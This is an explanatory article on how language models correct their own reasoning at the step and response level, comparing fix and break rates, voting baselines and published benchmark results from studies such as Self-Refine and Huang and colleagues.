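# Step-level and response-level self-correction in language models

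## What self-correction is and when it raises accuracy

In self-correction, a large language model finds and fixes mistakes in its own output while answering a question, not during training. In step-level correction, the model fixes a particular step of its written reasoning, such as a calculation or a deduction, and continues from there. In response-level correction, it completes a response, from the first step to the final answer, and then revises or replaces the whole response.

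Early studies reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them, but other studies soon found that the answers got worse. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and traced much of the disagreement to loosely stated questions and unfair tests. Researchers can address both problems fairly simply by distinguishing the different meanings of "self-correction" and by counting the right answers it makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it fixes.

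### How an early mistake spreads

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it uses the question and its answer so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

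In ordinary generation, a model cannot delete a wrong line, so it makes both step-level and response-level corrections by writing more text after it.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers. This helps a great deal on problems with several parts because later steps can use the results already written. But later steps can also use wrong results. If step 2 contains a wrong total, step 3 adds to that total, and the answer can be wrong even if all the later arithmetic is correct. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error and no error were ever corrected, a ten-step solution would be error-free about 90% of the time and a hundred-step solution about 37% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real errors are not independent and models sometimes recover. Still, the problem gets worse as solutions get longer, and *Solving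 a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) treats the granularity of correction as critical for tasks with thousands or millions of dependent steps.

A wrong step does not guarantee a wrong answer. The model computes its next token from the text so far, including the wrong step, and the most likely continuation may be a remark that something is wrong.

### Four separate choices

The contrast between steps and responses usually bundles together four choices that a designer could make independently.

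Types of self-correction differ in their unit (a single step or a complete response), their timing (during generation or afterwards), what triggers them and what information they use. Self-correction is spontaneous if the model begins it while generating, without a prompt asking for it, and prompted if an instruction or a fixed procedure outside the model triggers it. Intrinsic self-correction uses only the question and the model's own output, whereas external feedback adds new information, such as test results, a search result, another model's critique or a person's comment.

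The literature only partly separates these. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, sort methods by the source, format and timing of feedback. Kamoi and colleagues use "generation-time correction" and "step-level correction" interchangeably. This obscures the possibility of correcting one bad step in a finished answer and leaving the rest alone.

The standard step-level type comes from *S3C-MATH* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to interrupt themselves in the middle of a mathematical solution. The model corrects a single step during generation, starts the correction itself and receives no new information. The standard response-level type differs in all four respects. The model writes a complete program, someone or something runs it, and the model then gets the error message with a request to try again.

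Many procedures fall between step-level and response-level correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without outside information. Yan and colleagues also built a comparison version of their training data in which the model completes a full attempt, reviews it unprompted and redoes it if it finds a fault. Pan and colleagues describe proof-writing systems that guide the model with automated feedback on each step as it writes the proof.

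| Procedure | Unit | Timing | Started by | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard step-level correction | Step | During generation | The model | None new |
| Standard response-level correction | Response | After generation | A prompt or fixed procedure | Often external feedback |
| Review of a whole answer without help | Response | After generation | A prompt | None new |
| Unprompted check of a finished attempt | Response | After the attempt, within the same output | The model | None new |
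| Outside feedback on each step of a proof | Step | During generation | A fixed procedure | External feedback |

If a model trained to fix its steps becomes more accurate and a model asked to review its answers becomes less accurate, the difference may have nothing to do with the unit of correction. The two set-ups also differ in who starts the correction and in how the models were trained.

### One problem, corrected two ways

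Yan and colleagues illustrate how self-correction works with a problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Cecilia's new puppy eats 1 cup of food a day for the first 180 days and 2 cups a day after that. The task is to find how many 110-cup bags she uses in the first year. The puppy eats 180 cups in the first 180 days and 2 × 185 = 370 cups in the remaining 185, for a total of 550 cups, or exactly five bags.

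Two models built on DeepSeek-Math attempted the problem. One had trained on ordinary worked solutions, the other on those plus solutions that contain a wrong step and its correction. Under greedy decoding, their first two steps are almost identical and contain the same mistake. Both calculate 180 cups for the first 180 days, then 2 × 365 = 730 cups for the rest. The second figure applies the higher ration to a full year instead of only the days left after the first 180.

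The uncorrected model then adds 180 and 730 to get 910, divides by 110 to get 8.27, rounds up and answers 9 bags.

The other model stops right after the wrong step and writes that it has made a mistake. It then recomputes the step as 2 × (365 − 180) = 370, adds 180 to reach 550, divides, and arrives at 5 bags.

Between its apology and the new step, the model gives a muddled explanation. It writes that it should have used a variable for the number of days the puppy will live after day 180, to allow for a longer or shorter life. But the question asks only about the first year, so the puppy's lifespan is irrelevant and the stated reason for the correction is wrong. The new step does not use this variable and correctly subtracts 180 from 365. This is one example selected for the paper, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to be wary of reading such explanations as accounts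 of how the model found the fix.

Response-level revision would start from the finished solution and its answer of 9, perhaps with a prompt to check the work. The model would have to detect a problem with the answer it had just derived in six steps, trace it to step 2, and redo that step and the total, division and rounding that depend on it. Or it could solve the problem again from scratch. Either way, it would write most of a second solution, while the step-level model wrote only one extra step.

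Waiting also has an advantage, because the total of 910 cups is easy to check. A puppy that ate 2 cups every day of the year would eat only 730, so 910 is impossible. No such check exists at step 2, where the product, 730, looks correct. Only some kinds of external feedback would help. A calculator would confirm every operation in the wrong solution, because the error is in the set-up and not the arithmetic. A message that 9 is the wrong answer would at least tell the model to look again.

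### Detection, localisation and repair

The puppy example involves three tasks. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, localisation is finding the first wrong step, and repair is producing a correct one. Detection and localisation are almost a single task when a model stops immediately after a bad step, but they are separate tasks when it reviews a finished response.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to measure error detection and error correction separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, using three models now well behind the state of the art: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat. Li collected each model's wrong solutions, asked the model whether each was correct, and separately asked it to check the steps and fix any errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled 81.5% of its 168 wrong solutions as incorrect but fixed only 26.8% of the 168. Claude 3 Haiku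 labeled just 10.1% of its 148 wrong solutions as incorrect but fixed 29.1% of the 148.

So the model that hardly ever acknowledged an error corrected slightly more of them. Li suggests that a model asked to review a problem can solve it again and reach the right answer without recognising that the old one was wrong. The detection figures are hard to interpret, however, because the test contained only wrong solutions, and a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 81.5% may reflect an ability to detect errors or just a tendency to label solutions wrong, and this experiment can't separate the two.

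Li also gave the models hints about where the error was, using the models' own guesses. The repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. According to the paper's abstract, hints hurt all three models, but in its results DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 out of 30 to 8. A wrong guess directs the repair to the wrong place, so the drop is at least as much evidence of poor localisation as of any harm from knowing where an error is.

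Kamoi and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in self-correction is judging the response rather than acting on a sound judgement. From their reading of studies up to mid-2024, they conclude that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it only in tasks where checking is exceptionally easy. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list one name at a time. In the Game of 24, where a player must combine four given numbers to make 24, a proposed answer can be checked by working out the expression. Most reasoning is harder to check. Liangming Pan, who led the earlier survey, told a reporter for the Communications of the ACM article *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that accurate feedback is the hardest part, especially when it is wanted before the response is complete. A model trying to correct a step needs feedback at that stage.

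### Fix rate, break rate and the starting point

A correction procedure can introduce errors as well as repair them. Let A be the model's initial accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly before correction. Let f be the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that correction makes right, and let b be the break rate, the share of right answers that correction makes wrong.

Of the answers that started right, a fraction 1 − b survives, which contributes A(1 − b) to the final accuracy. Of those that started wrong, a fraction f becomes right, which contributes (1 − A)f. Therefore

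new accuracy = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)f

Subtracting A leaves a change of (1 − A)f − Ab. Correction raises accuracy when the first term is larger than the second, and dividing both by b(1 − A) gives the condition

f/b > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side is the initial ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a procedure fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, so f/b is 6. A model that starts at 50% accuracy has a ratio of 1, and it rises to 0.475 + 0.15 = 62.5%. A model that starts at 90% has a ratio of 9, and it falls to 0.855 + 0.03 = 88.5% because it has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix.

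*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the chance that a right answer stays right from the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same identity and shows that self-correction raises accuracy only if the ratio of the fix rate f (wrong answers made right) to the break rate b (right answers made wrong) exceeds 3 at 75% initial accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a break rate above about 5.3% lowers accuracy even if the model fixes every error.

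Measured cases behave this way. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 models with publicly available weights to revise their own answers without new information and tracked which answers changed. The figures below follow from those counts. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy after revision |
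|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 87.6% |

When a model is already accurate, keeping its right answers matters more than fixing its wrong ones. The two Llama models fix the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one also changes almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still gains 25.5 points because it started with so few right answers. The larger one spoils a much smaller share of its right answers, yet loses about a point. Olmo fixes a smaller share of its errors than either Llama model, but its accuracy rises because it keeps nearly all its right answers.

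These rates do not transfer from one setting to another. If Llama-3.1-8B kept its two rates but started at 80% accuracy, revision would lower its accuracy to about 72%. It would probably not keep them, since the errors that remain at 80% are likely to be harder ones. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, more in set-up and logic than in calculation, and that these errors resist self-correction. The evidence is thin, resting on DeepSeek-Chat's 5 repairs out of 30. If the pattern is real, though, strong models need a higher fix rate to gain from revision but achieve a lower one. The wording of the request to revise also matters. When Zhang held the first answers on BoolQ fixed and varied only this wording, more forceful invitations to switch answers added more breaks than fixes.

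If each round of self-correction fixes a constant fraction f of wrong answers and breaks a constant fraction b of right ones, accuracy converges on f/(f + b). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for the chance of answering a single question correctly. With f = 0.30 and b = 0.05, the limit is 85.7%. A model that starts at 50% rises to 62.5% after one round and 70.6% after two, while a model that starts at 90% falls towards the limit. Constant rates are a strong assumption. Reitich chained two different correcting calls and compared the result with what their separately measured rates predicted. The two agreed closely on average, but in one group of tasks a predicted rate was off by 13 percentage points.

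Many papers report only accuracy before and after self-correction, which is not enough to calculate f and b. Huang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems in 2023, the number right fell from 191 to 183. As Reitich points out, the model could have broken 8 answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 errors. In another version of the experiment, an oracle that knew the true answers stopped the model from changing any that were already right. This sets b to zero by construction, so accuracy cannot fall. The number right rose from 191 to 195, which means the model fixed four errors. Results obtained with an oracle therefore provide evidence about how well a model fixes wrong answers, but not about whether it would leave right answers alone without one.

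Without an oracle, a designer can try to lower the break rate by revising only some answers. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide whether to ask for a revision, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the classifier blocked the revisions and left it at 56.1%. Zhang presents these classifier results as exploratory.

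### What else the same computation could buy

A gain over the first answer does not show that correcting was worthwhile, partly because the first answer may have been needlessly poor. Kamoi and colleagues found several well-known studies that gave the model a weak prompt for its first attempt and a better one for the revision. Llama-3.1-8B's starting score of 17.4% in Zhang's test may also have been needlessly low, since Yan and colleagues got 81.1% on GSM8K from the earlier Llama-3-8B after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, with no self-correction in the data.

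The other problem is the amount of computation self-correction takes. Self-Refine, a method in which a model alternately criticises and rewrites its answer, makes seven calls to the model if it runs for three rounds. The same number of calls could produce seven fresh attempts at the question. The standard way to use fresh attempts is self-consistency, which samples several independent solutions at a non-zero temperature, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. Kamoi and colleagues classify self-consistency as a rival to self-correction rather than a form of it because the model never criticises or rewrites anything.

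Voting can work even when a model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that reaches the right answer only 30% of the time. The right answer still wins the vote if the other attempts are spread over many wrong answers, each well below 30%. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra samples make that wrong answer more likely to win. Overall, the gains are large. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reported that voting over 40 samples per question improved arithmetic accuracy in all four models it tested. The Guide reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM-540B.

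Whether self-correction appears to raise accuracy can depend on what it is compared with. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K using multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but voting among the same number of independent responses scored 88.2%.

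Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made the comparison stricter by counting every token a method generates, including critiques, and comparing each method with voting that used the same number of tokens. The study tested small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, the method scored lower than voting, and at 7 billion parameters the rewriting methods still trailed by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

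One part of that study isolates the model's judgement. The model generated eight solutions and chose the best one, and Mirzaei compared this with a majority vote over the same eight. At 1.5 billion parameters, majority voting was more accurate by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks. At 7 billion, the margins were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The study also tested Reflexion, a method that retries only if the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labelled every answer correct, so it detected none of its errors and never retried. Both f and b in the formula were therefore zero, and the method amounted to a single attempt.

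These results come from small and older models, so they do not settle the question for the strongest current systems. There are also better ways to organise revision than simply asking the model to try again. In *CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026), a small separate network uses the language model's confidence at each token to decide whether to accept the answer, have the model re-examine it or have it try another approach. On competition mathematics, with DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-32B, this method matched or beat a vote over 512 samples after an average of 2.7 rounds, using about 190 times fewer tokens. The saving is impressive, but the benefit of further votes tails off long before 512 samples, so the baseline uses much of its compute for little gain. A vote using the same compute as CoRefine would be the test Mirzaei has in mind.

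Voting on every question also wastes computation. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied small models with five samples per question and compared constant voting with an oracle that chose whether to vote on each question. The oracle was more accurate in all twelve settings and used 23% to 30% of the computation.

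## Asking a model to review its whole answer without new information

The most direct way to get a model to correct a finished response is to show it the response and ask for a better one. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general method that works without extra training, tools or a second model.

### The Self-Refine loop

Self-Refine uses three prompts. In the first, the model is asked for an answer; in the second, it is shown the question and its answer and asked for feedback; in the third, it is also given the feedback and asked for a new version. The model repeats the last two steps, with the earlier versions still in view, until the feedback contains a signal to stop or it has completed four rounds. The prompts include worked examples to steer the model towards feedback that identifies a specific fault and proposes a fix. In one case, the model had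 written a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its feedback was that this was slow and the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and it used the formula in its next version.

The method relies on faults being easier to recognise than to avoid. Madaan and colleagues compare it to a person who quickly writes a blunt email, rereads it and makes it more polite.

"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a conversation, judges preferred the refined reply in 74.6% of comparisons and the original in 25.4%. When it had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, refinement raised its score from 15% to 45%. Scores on grade-school mathematics barely changed. GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%.

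The mathematics result arose because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, which left nothing to revise. Gains exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Mathematical errors are harder to see in the text than a missing concept or a dull reply, because a wrong solution can read as smoothly as a right one.

How much feedback matters depends on the task. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs at its first attempt, 24.8% after rewriting with no feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. When it rewrote passages to reverse their sentiment, it scored zero with no feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 43.2% with specific feedback.

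### The 2023 tests on reasoning

Huang and colleagues ran a similar loop, for up to two rounds, on questions with a single right answer. Their tests included CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They ran GPT-3.5 on the full tests, which have more than 1,200 questions each, and the other models on 200 questions from each test, so one question changes those models' accuracy by half a percentage point.

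| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
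| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every model ended with a lower score than it started with on both tests. Some of the losses could be chance, such as GPT-4-Turbo's two questions out of 200 on CommonSenseQA, but GPT-3.5's drop on the same test is too large for that. Llama-2's three scores on GSM8K match what would happen if each review made about 42% of its correct answers wrong and fixed about 20% of its wrong ones.

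The wording of the request explains part of this. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one question, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75, then wrote on review that it had made a mistake and changed to a wrong answer. On another question, which it had first got wrong, it reported a mistake in almost the same words and then fixed it. Such a report is therefore weak evidence that a mistake exists. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options on CommonSenseQA often seem somewhat relevant, so a model told to find a problem can easily make a case for one of them.

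More neutral wording reduced the loss of accuracy. When the prompt only asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, the model got one fewer question right out of 200 on each test. With the same wording, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62.0% to 41.5%. None of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on these two models improved accuracy.

### Where the earlier gains came from

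Earlier studies had reported large improvements on the same tests, but Huang and colleagues could reproduce them only by having an oracle stop the loop once the answer was correct. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle, but fell to 41.8% without it. Much of that rise requires no reasoning, because each question has five options and another round means the last choice was wrong. A model that guessed at random among the untried options would fix a quarter of its errors in the first round and half of them after two, reaching 87.9%. GSM8K doesn't list possible answers, so its oracle result is better evidence that the model can repair its errors. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on that test, fixing about a third of its errors.

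The second criticism is that researchers had compared multi-agent debate with too few independent attempts. Debate scored 83.2% using six responses, while a vote scored 82.5% with three responses and 85.3% with six. With nine responses, voting's lead grew to about five points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate gains from agreement among several attempts, as voting does, and that the agents' criticism of each other adds nothing measurable.

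Huang and colleagues' last criticism is of Self-Refine, which included a task of writing a sentence from 20 to 30 concepts. It scored responses by the share of concepts they used, but the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them. That requirement appeared only at the feedback stage, when the model looked for missing concepts. In a rerun with the original prompts, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. Huang and colleagues then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts. Coverage on the first attempt rose to 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

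These results changed how researchers read the earlier literature. By mid-2024, Kamoi and colleagues had found no study in which a prompted model successfully corrected its own responses using its own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

### Newer models on checkable problems

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for those favourable tasks. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, and solving it means finding values that make every clause true. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking a proposed set takes one pass through the list.

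The study also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On SAT, the model answered one prompt, then checked and revised its answer in response to a second. On the other two, it wrote a separate critique before revising. The models ran at temperature zero, without tools or access to the true answers. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after self-correction.

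| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
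| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The last row combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through and Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam. Gains outnumber losses 18 to 2, which is very different from the 2023 results, although many of the smaller gains are not statistically significant.

In the best case, Mistral Large on SAT changed 32.5% of all items from wrong to right and 2.1% from right to wrong. Its first answers were 65.4% wrong and 34.6% right, so its fix rate was about 50% and its break rate about 6%. The ratio of the two is about 8, far above the 0.53 needed to break even at that starting accuracy. Final accuracy was 65.0%, with 32.5 points from answers that stayed right and 32.5 from answers the model corrected.

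On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75% of all items and broke 13.25%. Its initial accuracy was 35.0%, so it fixed 19.6% of its wrong answers (the fix rate) and broke 37.9% of its right ones (the break rate). The ratio of fix rate to break rate was 0.52, below the 0.54 needed to maintain accuracy, which fell to 34.5%. Accuracy changed by only half a point, although 104 of the 400 answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

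Accuracy can rise after review even when a model switches many of its answers aimlessly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22 of 200 questions right at first and 27 after review, but it changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones. A model that starts at 11% has so few right answers to lose that nearly random switching does little harm to its score, so the gain is poor evidence that the model can tell good answers from bad ones.

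A similar case comes from the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro Preview replaced its first clue 38.4% of the time, and its average score rose from 1.89 to 2.07.

### Why checkable constraints lower the break rate

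Suppose a model is asked to satisfy three clauses, "x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or x₃", and "not x₂ or not x₃". It proposes that x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false. The first clause holds because x₁ is true, the second because x₃ is true, and the third because x₂ is false. A reviewer that checks each clause would reject this answer only if it misread one. If the model had proposed that all three variables are true, the third clause would fail, and the check would show that the answer is wrong and that x₂ or x₃ must change.

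A right answer thus passes a definite test, which protects it from revision. A question about which film a viewer would like has no such test, so a reviewer can always find an argument for another option. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed none of its roughly 177 right answers on SAT to wrong ones, but it did so with more than a third of its right answers on multiple-choice BBEH.

Being able to check an answer has less effect on the fix rate. A failed clause shows that the assignment must change, but changing one variable can make other clauses fail, and the model may have to search again. Mistral Large fixed only half of its wrong SAT answers even though it could test each new attempt.

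Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH. They had two language models rate 23 of its sub-tasks for how easy answers are to verify and how much reasoning they need, then compared these ratings with the average gain from self-correction. The gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, but almost no relation to initial accuracy. The largest gains were on logic puzzles about who lives in which house (16.2 points) and who is lying (13.4 points), while film recommendation had the worst result, a loss of 4.3 points. But the sub-task rated easiest to verify, which involves matching brackets, gained only 3.1 points, and for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Mistral Large the correlation with verifiability was weak and not significant.

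Two of the 2023 criticisms still partly apply to this study. It did not compare self-correction with voting or any other use of the same amount of computation. Stav and colleagues kept new facts about the problem out of the second SAT prompt, but only that prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one. Including this instruction in the first prompt might have produced some of the gain, as the extra sentence did in Huang's writing task.

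### How low the break rate has to be

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng measured break and fix rates over repeated rounds on GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several facts. They call the break rate the error introduction rate. o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. These add up to eight models, although the abstract gives the number as seven.

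The models that didn't lose accuracy all had break rates below 0.5%, which Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction. *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* reports a rate of about 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The boundary is unlikely to be general, because Mistral Large broke 6% of its right SAT answers and still nearly doubled its accuracy. A limit near 0.5% makes sense for models that are already very accurate and rarely fix their wrong answers. With 95% initial accuracy and a fix rate of 10%, self-correction breaks even at a break rate of 0.53%.

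Liu and Meng also changed the break rate directly, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between models. When the prompt required verification first, GPT-4o-mini's break rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% break rate can lower the score by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

The prompt stopped the harm but produced almost no benefit. A break rate of zero does not by itself show that a model judges its answers well. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B could choose to keep or change its answers to GSM8K problems. It kept every readable answer and finished with the same 533 right answers it started with, but 432 of the readable answers were kept by default because the model gave no clear decision. Liu and Meng suggest that prompts can keep the break rate low, but that raising the fix rate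 probably requires training.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, over repeated rounds of self-correction, models get worse at recognising the right answers that remain in the loop. This may be partly a selection effect, because a right answer remains in the loop only if the model has already rejected it at least once. Self-correction in that study still fixed more answers than it broke.

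The gain from revising can depend more on a model's initial accuracy than on its skill at revising. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to check its draft, answers them and then revises. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, it fixed 52.1% of its wrong answers and broke 6.7% of its right ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fixed only 31.6% and broke 8.1%. Both rates are better on HotpotQA, but the formula predicts a gain of about 0.2 points there and 19 on GPQA, because Claude's initial accuracy was 88.3% on HotpotQA and 32.3% on GPQA.

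On their wider benchmark, with about 100 questions per test, several methods that use no outside information raised average scores. Self-Refine added 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, but a version of Reflexion without its usual tools lost 18.8 points on GSM8K. Asking the models to reason step by step in a single call gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, about as much as Self-Refine, but lost 2.5 on MATH. Self-Refine also gained 22 points on GPQA, but from an average of 18.6%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on the usual four-option version of that test. Many of the first answers may therefore have failed because of their format, which a second call could fix without improving the scientific reasoning.

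### Open-ended and multiple-choice answers

The form of the answer also affects how often a model changes it. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six small and mid-sized models the same questions with and without answer options, and had them review their answers for up to five rounds. Some questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, and others invited common misconceptions.

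On open-ended questions, the models changed their answers often. Many early changes were improvements, but over later rounds the models replaced more and more right answers with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, they seldom changed their answers, whether right or wrong. In both formats, accuracy rarely improved after the first or second round. Some of the extra changes on open-ended questions could come from the scoring, since another language model judged whether each answer was right.

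Multiple-choice questions do not guarantee stable answers, since GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems, while Rahmani and colleagues asked the models to review their previous responses and give a final answer. A list of options gives a model alternatives to switch to if the prompt pushes it to change its answer, but the list alone gives it no reason to change.

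The effect of switching answers depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, any switch turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. A model that is right 85% of the time and switches at random will therefore lose more than five right answers for each wrong one it corrects. Zhang's results are consistent with this. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On an open-ended question, a model can replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, so random switching is even less likely to help. Revising open-ended answers helps only if the model does something better than switch at random, such as working the problem out again.

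### Why a model might not be right the first time

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer would not give the right one at the start. To explain the failures, they argue that a capable model with a well-designed prompt already gives the best response it can for that prompt and decoding rule. A request for review adds text with no useful information about the question, and this text may pull the model away from its best answer.

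This explains the 2023 results well, but it does not prove that review must fail. A model's first answer may not be the best it can produce, since greedy decoding does not always find the most likely complete answer and sampling draws only one of many possible answers at random. The second call also has a complete candidate answer to test, which the first call lacked. Review therefore adds computation and gives the model a different task, even though it adds no information about the problem. For SAT, checking a complete assignment clause by clause is much easier than finding one.

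Whether checking an answer is generally easier than solving the problem depends on how models check. *S²R* (2025) reports that models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again, even when the prompt tells them not to. Such a check is about as hard as the original problem and may repeat the original mistake. In tests built on Llama-3.1-8B, checking without solving again caught 78% of wrong first answers, compared with 67% for solving again, but it approved only 77% of right ones, compared with 87%. If a model is usually right, the additional right answers this method rejects will outnumber the additional wrong answers it catches.

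*The Self-Verification Cliff*, a more recent paper, tested models on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each problem and then chose one. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one on only 41.9%. It recovered 36% of the gain available from sampling, which implies a starting accuracy of about 35%. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. These models can recognise a right answer better than chance, which refutes the strongest form of the argument, but they often choose a wrong answer when one of their other attempts is right.

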